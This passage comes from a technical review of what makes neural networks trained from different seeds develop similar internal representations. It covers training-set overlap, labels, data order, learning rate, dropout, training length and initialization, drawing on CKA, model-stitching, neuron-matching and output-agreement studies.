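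The proof covers a linear target, normally distributed inputs and small initial weights, and follows training only until the network fits the target. Tsikouras and colleagues leave open the cases of more complex targets and larger initial weights.

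## Shared data, data order and learning rate

Two networks can have "the same data" in several senses. They may train on the same examples, or on different examples from the same distribution, such as two halves of one photo collection. Their labels, which define the task, may be the same or different. Even when the examples and labels are identical, the networks may train on them in a different order.

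An ordinary seed comparison uses the same data and learning rate, and perhaps the same data order, so it can't show which of these makes the networks agree. To find out, researchers have to vary one while keeping the others fixed.

### Overlap between training sets

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the fraction of examples that two training sets had in common from 0 to 1. The two sets always had the same size and, for images, the same classes, so the task did not change. The researchers trained ResNet-18 image classifiers, variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it, and small language models of a design called nanoGPT. They used ten pairs of networks per image dataset and six per text dataset, compared the last representation before the output with linear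 CKA, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The ends of these lines are:

| Networks and training data | CKA, no shared examples | CKA, all examples shared |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Classifiers, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| VAEs, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Language models, Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Sharing training examples made the classifiers and language models modestly more similar. Classifiers with no training images in common were about four fifths as similar to each other as classifiers with identical training sets. The corresponding figure for the language models was about nine tenths.

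Most of the difference between the CIFAR-100 classifiers also remained when their training sets were identical, with a CKA of only 0.57. The two networks in a pair must also have differed in their random draws, or their CKA would have been close to 1. Chance agreement probably contributes little to these numbers, because debiased CKA had almost the same range.

Li, Vu and colleagues suspect that their VAEs were too small to learn rich representations, which would explain why they found no trend. A simpler explanation is that a score of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. CIFAR-10 classifiers also scored roughly 0.9 to 0.95 at every overlap. With only ten classes, a few class-separating directions probably dominate the last layer, and any two accurate networks will share those directions.

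The effect of overlap was less regular on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers showed the CIFAR-100 classifiers handwritten digits, CKA rose by 0.07 from no overlap to full overlap, but a linear fit explained only 27% of the variation in the scores, compared with 98% on CIFAR-100 images. How similar the models appeared also depended on the measure. On a collection of children's stories, the Shakespeare models had a CKA of about 0.8 but shared only 10 to 15% of their nearest neighbours. Their broad arrangement of the texts was similar, but the texts closest to each other mostly differed between models.

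### A new seed or new images

These pairs differed in their seeds at every level of overlap, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of changing the images. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, separated the effects of seed and images. They trained ten nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same images in the same order, varying only the initial weights. For each layer, they listed the distances between all pairs of 1,000 test images and measured the agreement between two networks as the squared correlation between their lists.

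The networks had nearly the same accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%, but their agreement fell with depth. In the last layer, the lists shared only 44% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.67. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so it makes the networks look less alike than the correlation would. In a second design with seven layers, the lowest shared variance was 71%.

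Mehrer and colleagues split the training images into two halves, each with the same ten categories, and trained five networks on each half. They then compared networks that had started from the same weights but trained on different halves. Agreement fell by about as much as it did when only the initial weights changed.

The two effects don't seem to be additive. The CIFAR-100 classifiers of Li, Vu and colleagues already differed in their seeds, and removing all shared images lowered their CKA by only 0.12. Perhaps many solutions work and either change alone is enough to lead training to a different one, so the second change makes less difference. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different datasets and similarity scores.

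Mehrer and colleagues also found that the networks agreed well on how categories lie relative to each other, but much less on how individual images lie within a category. When they averaged the activity for all images in each category and compared the distances between these averages, the networks shared 88% of the variance. Averages over random groups of images agreed less reliably, so averaging alone doesn't explain the high score. This makes sense because training on category labels rewards a network for separating frogs from trucks, but not for arranging the frog images in any particular way.

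Both studies compared whole layers rather than individual neurons, so it is unclear whether training on shared images also gives two networks more matching neurons.

### The same images with different labels

If the labels determine much of the arrangement, changing them should have a large effect even when the images stay the same. Li, Vu and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, each network learned the same number of classes, and the researchers varied how many classes the two networks shared. Networks that shared more classes also shared more images, so the test varied both kinds of overlap at once.

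For networks trained on CIFAR-100 classes, going from no shared classes to all shared classes raised CKA from 0.41 to 0.70 on handwritten digits and from 0.39 to 0.63 on photographs of house numbers. For language models, sharing more text collections raised CKA from 0.58 to 1.00 on text from collections that neither model had trained on.

In one exception, CKA fell from 0.76 to 0.65 as the overlap grew, on CIFAR-100 images from the classes that both networks had learned. It hardly changed in the same test with TinyImageNet. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the fall to the features spreading over a wider range when the overlap is high. This doesn't explain the fall, because linear CKA ignores the overall scale of a representation.

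The choice of test images is a more likely cause of the fall in scores. The test images came from the classes that the networks shared, so more overlap meant more classes in the test. Two networks may arrange a few classes more similarly than many, which would also fit the higher scores for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100. If so, the fall is weak evidence about how similar the networks were.

The second test kept the images fixed. Li, Vu and colleagues built a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K, in which every image has a shape, a digit and a colour. Both networks in a pair trained on the same images, but their labels could refer to different attributes:

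| Labels of the two networks | Classes per network | CKA (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape for one, digit for the other | 8 and 10 | 0.01 |
| Two attributes each, one of them in common | 80 or 100 | 0.33 |
| All three attributes for both | 800 | 0.65 |

All of these networks classified at least 98% of the test images correctly. Two accurate networks can therefore train on identical images and still have almost unrelated last layers. If shape and digit vary independently, a layer that keeps only the shape has nothing in common with one that keeps only the digit.

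The number of classes in this experiment grew along with the overlap, so some of the rise from 0.01 to 0.65 could come from more detailed labels, which force a network to keep more information about each image. But this is unlikely to explain why the shape and digit networks had almost nothing in common, since each could also have kept the other attribute.

Li, Vu and colleagues also ranked the causes by mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about the overlap from the CKA score. It was 0.36 for shared examples, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 for both together. This ranking is weak evidence about the size of the effects, because mutual information can be high when an effect is small but very consistent, and the three numbers come from different datasets.

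### Joining layers of different networks

All of these scores describe the last hidden layer. Earlier layers may depend less on the labels, as the experiment with random labels by Morcos and colleagues suggested. One can test this with model stitching, which attaches the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used this method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021).

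Suppose we keep the layers of network A after layer ℓ and replace the earlier ones with the first ℓ layers of network B. A small trainable layer s joins the two parts, while all the other weights stay frozen. The cost of the replacement is

stitching penalty = min_s L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ B_{≤ℓ}) − L(A)

where L is the error, ∘ means that one part feeds into the next, and the minimum is over all joining layers of a simple type. For convolutional networks, s forms weighted sums of B's channels at each position in the image. It can mix channels freely, so a low penalty is evidence about shared information and not about single units.

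The joining layer alone can't keep the penalty low. When the early layers came from an untrained network, the penalty was high, especially if the join was late in the network. But between CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, and it was similar for networks trained on separate sets of images. The CKA between networks that differed only in their initial weights was sometimes close to 0.

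Bansal and colleagues then changed the labels. They trained one network only to tell animals from objects, and others on partly random labels. The first half of the layers from each of these networks could replace the same layers in a normally trained network without making it perform worse. Only layers trained on completely random labels made it worse. Different tasks can therefore produce early layers that are interchangeable in this sense, even if the last layers have little in common.

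More training data also gave better layers. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and attached their early layers to the later layers of the 10,000-image network. The layers trained on 25,000 images improved that network's accuracy. The amount of data hardly mattered for the first few layers, but the middle layers got much worse with fewer images. The researchers also trained the first three and last three layers of a network on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network came within 2 percentage points of the original accuracy.

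This is good evidence that more data improves representations without making them incompatible with those of weaker networks. It doesn't show that two networks trained on 25,000 images each are more alike than two trained on 5,000 each. Networks trained on different amounts of data could be very dissimilar by CKA.

The measures disagree partly because they are sensitive to different changes in a layer. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 useless random units to a layer lowers CKA, but a joining layer can leave those units out.

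However, a joining layer may make two networks seem more alike than they are. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small ResNets it could successfully feed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the joining layer finds a representation different from the one the second network normally uses, but that leads to similar answers. A low penalty means that B's layer contains what the rest of A needs, but not necessarily that the two layers are alike.

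### Language models that share no text

Diffusion models trained on separate sets of faces can generate nearly the same images, but both sets consist of faces. When language models are trained on different languages, their training sets have much less in common. The sets share no sentences, and even their vocabularies differ.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared all 36 pairs of such models in nine languages. The models, from the Goldfish family, had the same design and comparable amounts of training text. The researchers gave each pair the same sentences in translation, averaged each model's activity over the words of a sentence with more weight on later words, and compared the last layers with linear CKA. As a control, they shuffled one language's sentences so that the translations no longer matched.

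On one standard collection of translations, the average CKA was 0.78 with the correct pairing and 0.17 after shuffling. The score is about 0.73 when rescaled so that the shuffled value becomes 0. Agreement was weaker for individual words matched with their translations, where CKA was 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling.

Stray English text in the other corpora is unlikely to be the cause. In a sample from each corpus, at most 0.1% of the lines were English. At that rate, a 1,000 MB corpus would contain about 1 MB of English, less than the smallest amount of text the Goldfish developers used to train any of these models.

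Similarity rose with each increase in training text, from 5 MB to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB, while the shuffled scores stayed low. The models trained on 5 and 10 MB had 39 million parameters and the others had 125 million, so the increase from 10 to 100 MB also came with a larger model. Model size stayed fixed for the other two increases, but if the models with more text also trained for more steps, it is unclear how much of the rise came from more varied text and how much from longer training.

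Similarity also depended on the languages. The English and German models had a CKA of 0.82, while the Chinese and Arabic models had 0.64. Across the 36 pairs, CKA fell as the grammatical distance between the languages grew (a rank correlation of −0.64). It was also lower for models that predicted text less well (−0.43).

The Goldfish models share a design, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to language. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, each trained on a different language. Their CKA averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

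In a further test on the Goldfish models, the researchers fitted a single rotation (possibly with a reflection) from one model's representations to another's, then used it to look up translations of new sentences. This found the right translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. The models therefore arranged sentences similarly, but along unrelated axes.

The rotation could also transfer usable information between the models. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's representation of one country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model in place of another country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when they inserted the German model's own representation of that country and about half when they inserted random activity. They describe this as flipping the model's prediction, but they measured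 only whether the probability of that capital rose, so the German model may often have kept its original answer.

These models were all trained to predict text, their texts describe much of the same world, and human languages share some structure. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that two networks can be very similar without sharing any training examples. Shared text might still increase similarity. English models trained on 100 MB and 1,000 MB were more similar to each other than to models of any other language, but this could be because they shared a language, and their training texts may not have overlapped.

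### The order of training stages

Changing the order of the data leaves the examples, labels and amount of training the same. In most seed comparisons, the order differs only by a shuffle. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, made a bigger change by reversing whole stages of training.

Pairs of small convolutional networks started from identical weights and learned to read handwritten digits. One network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, while the other began with 5 to 9. Networks tend to forget earlier tasks, so comparing them at this point would mostly have shown which digits each had seen last. Both networks therefore went through a common final stage with all ten digits, in which they received the same images in the same order. Mutlu then calculated

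history score = 1 − (CKA_conv2 + CKA_fc1)/2

where conv2 and fc1 are the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. A score of 0 means that the two networks agree perfectly in both layers.

Within the first 10,000 updates of the common stage (about 26 passes over the images), 16 of the 20 pairs reached a point where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. At that point, these 16 pairs had an average history score of 0.139, which corresponds to an average CKA of 0.86, and every score was at least 0.103.

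After 10,000 updates, the average score across all 20 pairs was 0.153. The two groups of networks had mean accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%, so the networks in a pair could have disagreed on at most about 2.9% of images, and they disagreed on 2.7%. If these figures refer to the same test images, the two networks hardly ever made the same mistake.

Longer common training did not remove the difference. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 updates, the average score rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190 at the end. Five pairs are too few to establish a real increase, but there was no sign of the score shrinking towards zero.

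The effect also appeared when both early stages had the same labels, so it doesn't depend on learning separate sets of digits. In this version, one stage used upright digits and the other used digits rotated by 90 degrees. The five pairs had an average score of 0.162 once their accuracies matched.

Both networks still contained nearly the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen fc1 layers from the main experiment. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers for the two histories differed by 0.09 percentage points on average. With 50, the gap was 0.58 points. The arrangement of the information therefore made a small difference when there were few labels.

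The persistence may arise because a ReLU unit doesn't learn from inputs for which it outputs zero. Units that stopped activating during the early stages might therefore preserve traces of those stages. Mutlu tested this with LeakyReLU, which passes on a small fraction of negative values so that every unit can keep learning. After 50,000 updates, the average score was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU at the same learning rate. The LeakyReLU score was lower in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

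A score of 0.139 is hard to interpret because Mutlu did not include pairs of networks that went through the stages in the same order and differed only in an ordinary random choice, such as the shuffling within a stage. The effect of reversing the stages could be larger or smaller than that of a new seed. Networks can also diverge without any difference in order, as those of Mehrer and colleagues did after seeing their images in exactly the same order.

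### Learning rate and dropout

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. The 200 CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues sorted into five clusters by learning rate came from an earlier study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). All of them trained on the same correctly labelled images, but they differed in their initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The researchers varied the learning rate to get networks that generalized to different degrees.

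Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare the networks at the eighth of their eleven convolutional layers. One of the five clusters was far from the other four, although all the networks had similar training losses. Networks in the same cluster were closer to each other than to networks in other clusters, even though they had different initial weights and data orders. Changing the learning rate could therefore matter more than changing the seed.

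Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used a very different test, silencing more and more channels in each network and measuring how quickly its accuracy dropped. When they plotted this against the network's error on new images, the networks formed almost exactly the same clusters as they had with PWCCA. The learning rate apparently affects how strongly a network depends on individual channels or small groups of them, which suggests that the PWCCA distances reflect an important change in the activity.

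The clusters show that a comparison between seeds needs a fixed learning rate, but they don't show whether a higher or lower rate makes networks from different seeds more alike. Fixing the rate can be tricky in width experiments, because the same rate can affect narrow and wide networks differently unless a parameterization such as μP adjusts for it.

Dropout has a clearer effect on similarity. It turns off randomly chosen units during training to keep the network from relying too much on any of them. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten networks at each of nine dropout levels. With a dropout probability of 0.6, the shared variance in the last layer rose from 44% to 65%. Images of the same category formed tighter clusters, and because the categories' relative positions were already similar across networks, this made the overall arrangement of images more similar too. At 0.8 the clusters were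 tighter still, but the categories' positions were less consistent across networks, and overall similarity fell.

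## Length of training and the influence of initialization

Networks with different seeds have unrelated weights before training. The evidence is mixed on whether longer training makes them more alike and reduces the influence of their starting weights, as it would if training drew them towards a common solution. Single units in language models show a small effect of roughly this kind. Outputs become more alike, then less, then more again, and the evidence on subspaces conflicts.

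### Ten seeds at each size

To track how similarity changes during training, researchers need checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from many points in several runs. The PolyPythia suite provides these for language models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each run trains on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. It has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten between steps 1 and 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. In the standard runs, different seeds train on the same documents but not the same sequences, because the training program shuffles the documents differently for each seed before joining them into sequences of equal length.

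*PolyPythias* concludes that the models' representations remain similar across seeds, but its measurements don't compare seeds directly. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict linguistic information such as parts of speech or sentiment from a model's activity. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the probes worked and how far each probe's subspace had rotated since the previous checkpoint. These measurements followed similar curves for all seeds. The probes had mostly stopped improving by about step 10,000, and their subspaces rotated less and less after that. Similar curves don't establish that the representations are similar, because two runs could learn parts of speech at the same pace and still store them along unrelated directions.

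### Matching neurons in GPT-2

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, counted matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. They compared one copy with each of the other four after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, which is 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. A neuron counted as matching if its excess correlation (its advantage over randomly mixed axes) was above 0.5. They also tried thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6:

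| Training steps | Matching above 0.4 | Matching above 0.5 | Matching above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share rose at every threshold, but most of the rise came in the first interval. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the whole increase from 4.74% to 5.71% is about 360 neurons. If the gains kept shrinking at this rate, the share would level off below 6%.

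In Nandan and colleagues' networks, most of the matching neurons had emerged by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. They say that these neurons emerge early, but without earlier checkpoints we can't tell how much sooner they matched.

The matches are fairly stable. More than 80% of the neurons that matched at one checkpoint still matched at a later one, and in the deepest layers more than 90% did. Some of the turnover may come from neurons near the threshold, since a tiny change in correlation can move them in or out of the count.

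Silencing the matching neurons changed the models' predictions considerably, so these neurons seem to be important. Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing all the *other* neurons had a minimal effect. This is hard to believe as stated, because it would mean that a model can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with little change to its predictions.

### Native and rotated axes

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, followed unit agreement from the very first step, using the PolyPythia models. They looked at the residual stream, the list of numbers that each block of a transformer receives, adds to and passes on. No activation function acts on these numbers one by one, so it isn't obvious why two runs should use the same axes for them.

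At each of 29 checkpoints, the researchers ran 627 sentences through two models of the same size, trained from different seeds, and recorded the models' activity. Using 60% of the sentences, they matched each unit of one model with the unit of the other that had the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They then measured the correlation of each pair on a separate 20%, which keeps chance matches from inflating the score. Finally, they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the matching.

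The native axes' average advantage over the rotated ones was 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. It grew at all five sizes, mostly after step 30,000 (about 60 billion tokens), and was still growing at the last checkpoint. The probes in *PolyPythias* had levelled off long before that. Single axes therefore seem to become more standardized late in training, after the models have learned most of their basic linguistic information.

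An advantage of 0.014 is tiny, however. In a separate analysis of fully trained models, matched units in two 160-million-parameter models from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.30, and a random rotation lowered it by only about 0.02. The researchers also searched for the rotation that gave the best matches, and it matched the models far better than the native axes did. Most of what the two models share is therefore not aligned with their individual units.

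Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about matching MLP neurons doesn't predict preferred axes in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the preference may come from Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the native axes differently from mixtures of them. A residual-stream coordinate that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons could also take on their tuning, and those neurons can match across runs.

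The correlations changed differently over training than the advantage of the native axes did. In the four larger sizes, the scores for native, rotated and optimally rotated axes all peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then dropped and only partly recovered. So by plain correlation, the units of two runs were most similar after about 1% of training.

This early peak may occur just because the models' activity varies along few directions at that stage. Suppose two models share a three-dimensional space and their axes point in random directions within it. With 768 units, as in the residual stream of the 160-million-parameter model, a unit's best match would typically have a correlation of about 0.999. In fifty dimensions, it would be about 0.45. As activity spreads over more directions, the matches get worse whichever axes one uses.

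The researchers also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two models' tables of similarities between sentences and is unaffected by rotations. RSA scores rose throughout training in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but peaked and then declined in small models. So in the larger models, the overall arrangements of the sentences became more alike even while the best matches between single units got worse.

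### Early alignment in vision networks

In image networks, subspaces seem to stop converging much sooner. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of convolutional networks from different seeds on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each layer, they used the Procrustes method to find the rotation that best fitted one network's activity to the other's, then measured the resulting correlation. They tracked this over the first ten of 80 or 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Most of the alignment appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked.

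The earliest layers hardly changed. Even before training, they compute something close to a linear function of the image, so a rotation can already align them well.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that alignment comes mainly from the images, the network design and the early dynamics of training, rather than the final solution to the task. They see this as a challenge to the contravariance principle, the idea that networks agree because hard tasks have few solutions. In support, they found the same early rise in alignment in networks trained without labels.

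The timing is evidence against the idea that networks become similar only as they approach the few most accurate solutions. But it doesn't show whether the similarity comes from the images or the task. One epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labelled photographs, so the labels have already driven thousands of updates by the time it ends. Labels also strongly affect similarity in late layers. When Li, Vu and colleagues trained networks on identical images with different labels, the last layers had a CKA as low as 0.01.

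There is also a reason why learning a task could produce alignment early. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how a network with one hidden layer and no activation function learns the properties of various animals and plants. Its training data contain several distinctions, such as animal versus plant or bird versus fish. Each has a strength s, which is larger if the distinction accounts for more of the data. Starting from a small value ε, the network learns it in a time of about

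t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate. The time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns the broad distinction between animals and plants well before it separates birds from fish. Strong distinctions also account for most of the variance in the hidden layer. If networks from different seeds learn the same strong distinctions first, a score such as Procrustes or CKA could be close to its final value while they are still learning many weaker ones. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn that their scores may miss gradual changes that matter for the task.

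They also tested single units, but only in trained networks. In convolutional networks, randomly rotating one network's axes usually lowered the one-to-one matching score. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, scores ranged across layers from 0.20 to 0.72 with the native axes and from 0.15 to 0.58 after rotation. In vision transformers, rotation made no clear difference. This might be a real difference between designs, but the transformers had trained for only 25 epochs. In language models, the native axes have only a small advantage, which appears late in training, so a similar effect in vision transformers would be easy to miss.

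Kapoor and colleagues compared two 160-million-parameter Pythia language models throughout training. Procrustes alignment generally peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 steps, and then stayed level or declined slightly. This conflicts with the RSA scores of de Varda and colleagues, which kept rising in models of the same size. Neither score depends on rotation, so the difference between units and subspaces can't explain the conflict. The two studies used different sentences and layers, and they may have prepared the activity differently. For example, de Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its activity was often orders of magnitude larger than other tokens'. Both scores would have to be applied to the same activity to find out whether most of a language model's training brings its subspaces closer to those of another run.

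### Four phases of agreement in outputs

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* follows the predictions of PolyPythia models through training. Its measure of agreement in a given context is

agreement = − average of Σ_s p(s) log( p(s)/q(s) )

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two seeds assign to token s as the next one, and the average is over pairs of seeds. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Agreement is therefore at most 0. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, it went through four phases:

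| Steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost constant | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | common tokens more often than rare ones, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | tokens that fit the context, in ways that differ between seeds |
| from 2,000 | rises slowly in larger models | tokens that fit the context, with better use of distant text |

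The models' loss fell throughout, even while their predictions were becoming less similar. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two contexts, each with one correct next token. At first, both models predict from word frequencies alone and give the correct token a probability of 0.1 in both contexts. Their average loss is 2.30 and the KL divergence between them is 0. Then the first model learns the first context and the second model learns the second, so each gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in the context it has learned. The average loss of each model drops to 1.50, but the average divergence between them rises to 0.44. When each has also learned the other context, the loss is 0.69 and the divergence is back to 0.

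Larger models reconverged faster. In the smallest models, agreement changed little after step 2,000, and they finished about as far apart as they had been before training. The final phase begins when the models get better at using distant context. Earlier work links this improvement to induction heads, parts of a transformer that can continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The paper suggests that induction heads may help stabilize training, but the only evidence so far is that the final phase and the improvement happen at the same time.

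Reconvergence was also uneven across tokens, which an average over all tokens hides. Models trained from different seeds came to agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they agreed less at the end of training than at the start.

The early phases overlap with the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero, which may have affected their timing. The result for the largest models, which have 410 million parameters, may also be slightly too low. The study used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and *PolyPythias* identifies seed 3 at this size as an outlier with a sudden jump in its loss. Four of the ten possible pairs include that seed.

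The models' answers to multiple-choice questions do not reconverge. *PolyPythias* compares answers between seeds on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak is probably an artifact of all models starting out with the same wrong default answers. After that, the larger models' probabilities moved slowly closer together, but apparently not enough to change their answers.

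### Similar outputs from different hidden layers

Similar outputs are weak evidence that networks are similar internally. Around step 256, networks trained from different seeds all predicted little more than word frequencies, so their outputs agreed strongly. Any hidden activity can produce these predictions if the output weights convert it to the right frequencies. Most of the growth in the advantage of the native axes came more than 30,000 steps later.

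Fully trained models can also produce closely matching outputs while their hidden layers differ in ways that matter. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models received each city only as a code, without its coordinates, so they had to infer a map from the statements. After 656,000 steps, the losses of all runs were within 5% of each other.

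The researchers then trained each model further on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. The four cities in each training question were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. On test questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 depending on the original seed, and the original loss was a poor predictor of this accuracy.

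To test whether the hidden layers were responsible, Yang and Park used one of the best runs as a teacher for two poor ones. They first trained the poor runs to copy the teacher's output probabilities. The KL divergence from the teacher fell from 0.06 to 0.03 in one run and from 0.10 to 0.02 in the other, but accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at about 0.07. When they instead trained the poor runs to copy the teacher's activity in the fifth layer, and continued this while the runs learned the new task, accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27.

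Even after copying, the models' top choices still differed for about one token in six. But copying the teacher's hidden activity transferred what made it better, while bringing the outputs closer did not. The researchers found the same with real language models. Copying the deep layers of a strong Pythia-160M run into a weak one raised accuracy on questions that require combining two facts from 0.256 to 0.403, compared with a control in which the weak run copied itself.

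### When the starting weights leave a trace

Yang and Park paired the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights did with another data order, or how well its data order did with other starting weights, so neither factor alone explained which runs did well.

A network without an activation function is simple enough to show exactly what remains of the starting weights. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the training data fixed the solution with the smallest weights, except for an arbitrary rotation R. Saxe and colleagues found that the weights of the two layers have a similar form throughout training:

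W_1 = Q √A Vᵀ and W_2 = U √A Q⁻¹

U and V again come from the training data, and A contains the strengths of the distinctions the network has learned so far. Q replaces R, and is an invertible matrix that depends on the starting weights and does not affect the outputs.

If the starting weights are small, Q is close to a rotation, so the hidden layers of different seeds have a CKA close to 1. If the starting weights are large, Q can also stretch some directions more than others, and the similarities between inputs then differ from seed to seed. Saxe and colleagues confirmed this by training pairs of networks from small and from large weights, with all the networks learning the same function. In the small-weight case, the similarity table of the outputs is the square of the hidden layer's table, so agreement in outputs implies subspace agreement, which is not true with large starting weights.

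Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, use an even smaller network to explain why longer training may not help. It has one hidden unit and two weights, a and c, and its output is c·a·x. If training proceeds in tiny steps, a changes at a rate proportional to c, and c at the same rate times a. As a result,

a² − c² = constant

Suppose the task requires c·a = 1. A network that starts with both weights at 0.1 ends with both at 1. One that starts with a = 3 and c = 0.1 ends with a = 3.02 and c = 0.33. Both networks reach zero error, so further training changes nothing.

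In a network with several units, this can lower CKA. For example, two networks can each have two hidden units with independent inputs, and start with every weight at 0.1 except one. The exception is a = 3, which is in the first unit for one seed and in the second unit for the other. After training, the two networks compute the same function, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.22. Mean CCA and the correlations between matching units are still 1, because matching units differ only in scale.

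Das and colleagues tested whether such traces survive in a realistic setting. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, multiplying the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten seeds for each factor. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and 128 images per update, every version reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images. Average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed this gap. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points after 300 epochs.

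Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how much training has erased. What matters is how much certain effects have added up over all the steps:

| What erases the initial scale | Accumulated amount |
|---|---|
| The noise and finite step size of SGD | (1/B) Σ η² |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step | λ Σ η |
| The separate scaling of each weight in Adam and similar methods | Σ η |

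Here η is the learning rate at each step, B is the number of images per update, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With low-learning-rate SGD, the first amount was about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, because squaring a small learning rate makes it much smaller.

Weight decay worked much faster. In the network with two weights, it shrinks a² − c² by a factor of e^(−2λΣη), so 15% of the difference remains when λΣη is 0.94 and less than 0.01% when it is 4.7. The ResNets behaved similarly, with accuracy varying by 17.4 percentage points across initial scales at 0.94 and by less than 1 point at 4.7. With a standard training recipe of high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the differences between initial scales disappeared and test accuracy reached 94.2%. The formulas come from linear networks, and Das and colleagues treat them as a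 guide for ResNets rather than a proven law.

Longer training therefore removes the effect of the initial scale only if the training method includes something that gradually reduces it. Even then, seeds aren't interchangeable, because two seeds usually start with weights of the same overall size that point in different directions. Das and colleagues varied only the size, and they measured accuracy, not the similarity of hidden layers. Adam removes most of the effect of scale in the ResNets, but Pythia models trained with Adam from different seeds still make different predictions and have mostly different axes.

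Other effects of initialization and early training can also persist. Tsikouras and colleagues trained ReLU networks from small starting weights, and the initialization still determined how much each neuron contributed. Mutlu gave networks identical starting weights but trained them in different orders, and 50,000 further updates on the same data did not remove the resulting differences.

If the linear case is a good guide, small starting weights and weight decay should increase subspace agreement but have little effect on unit agreement, because neither determines the rotation. One could test this by training several seeds at each initial scale, with and without weight decay, and comparing both kinds of agreement in the hidden layers.

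## How the number of matching neurons changes with model size

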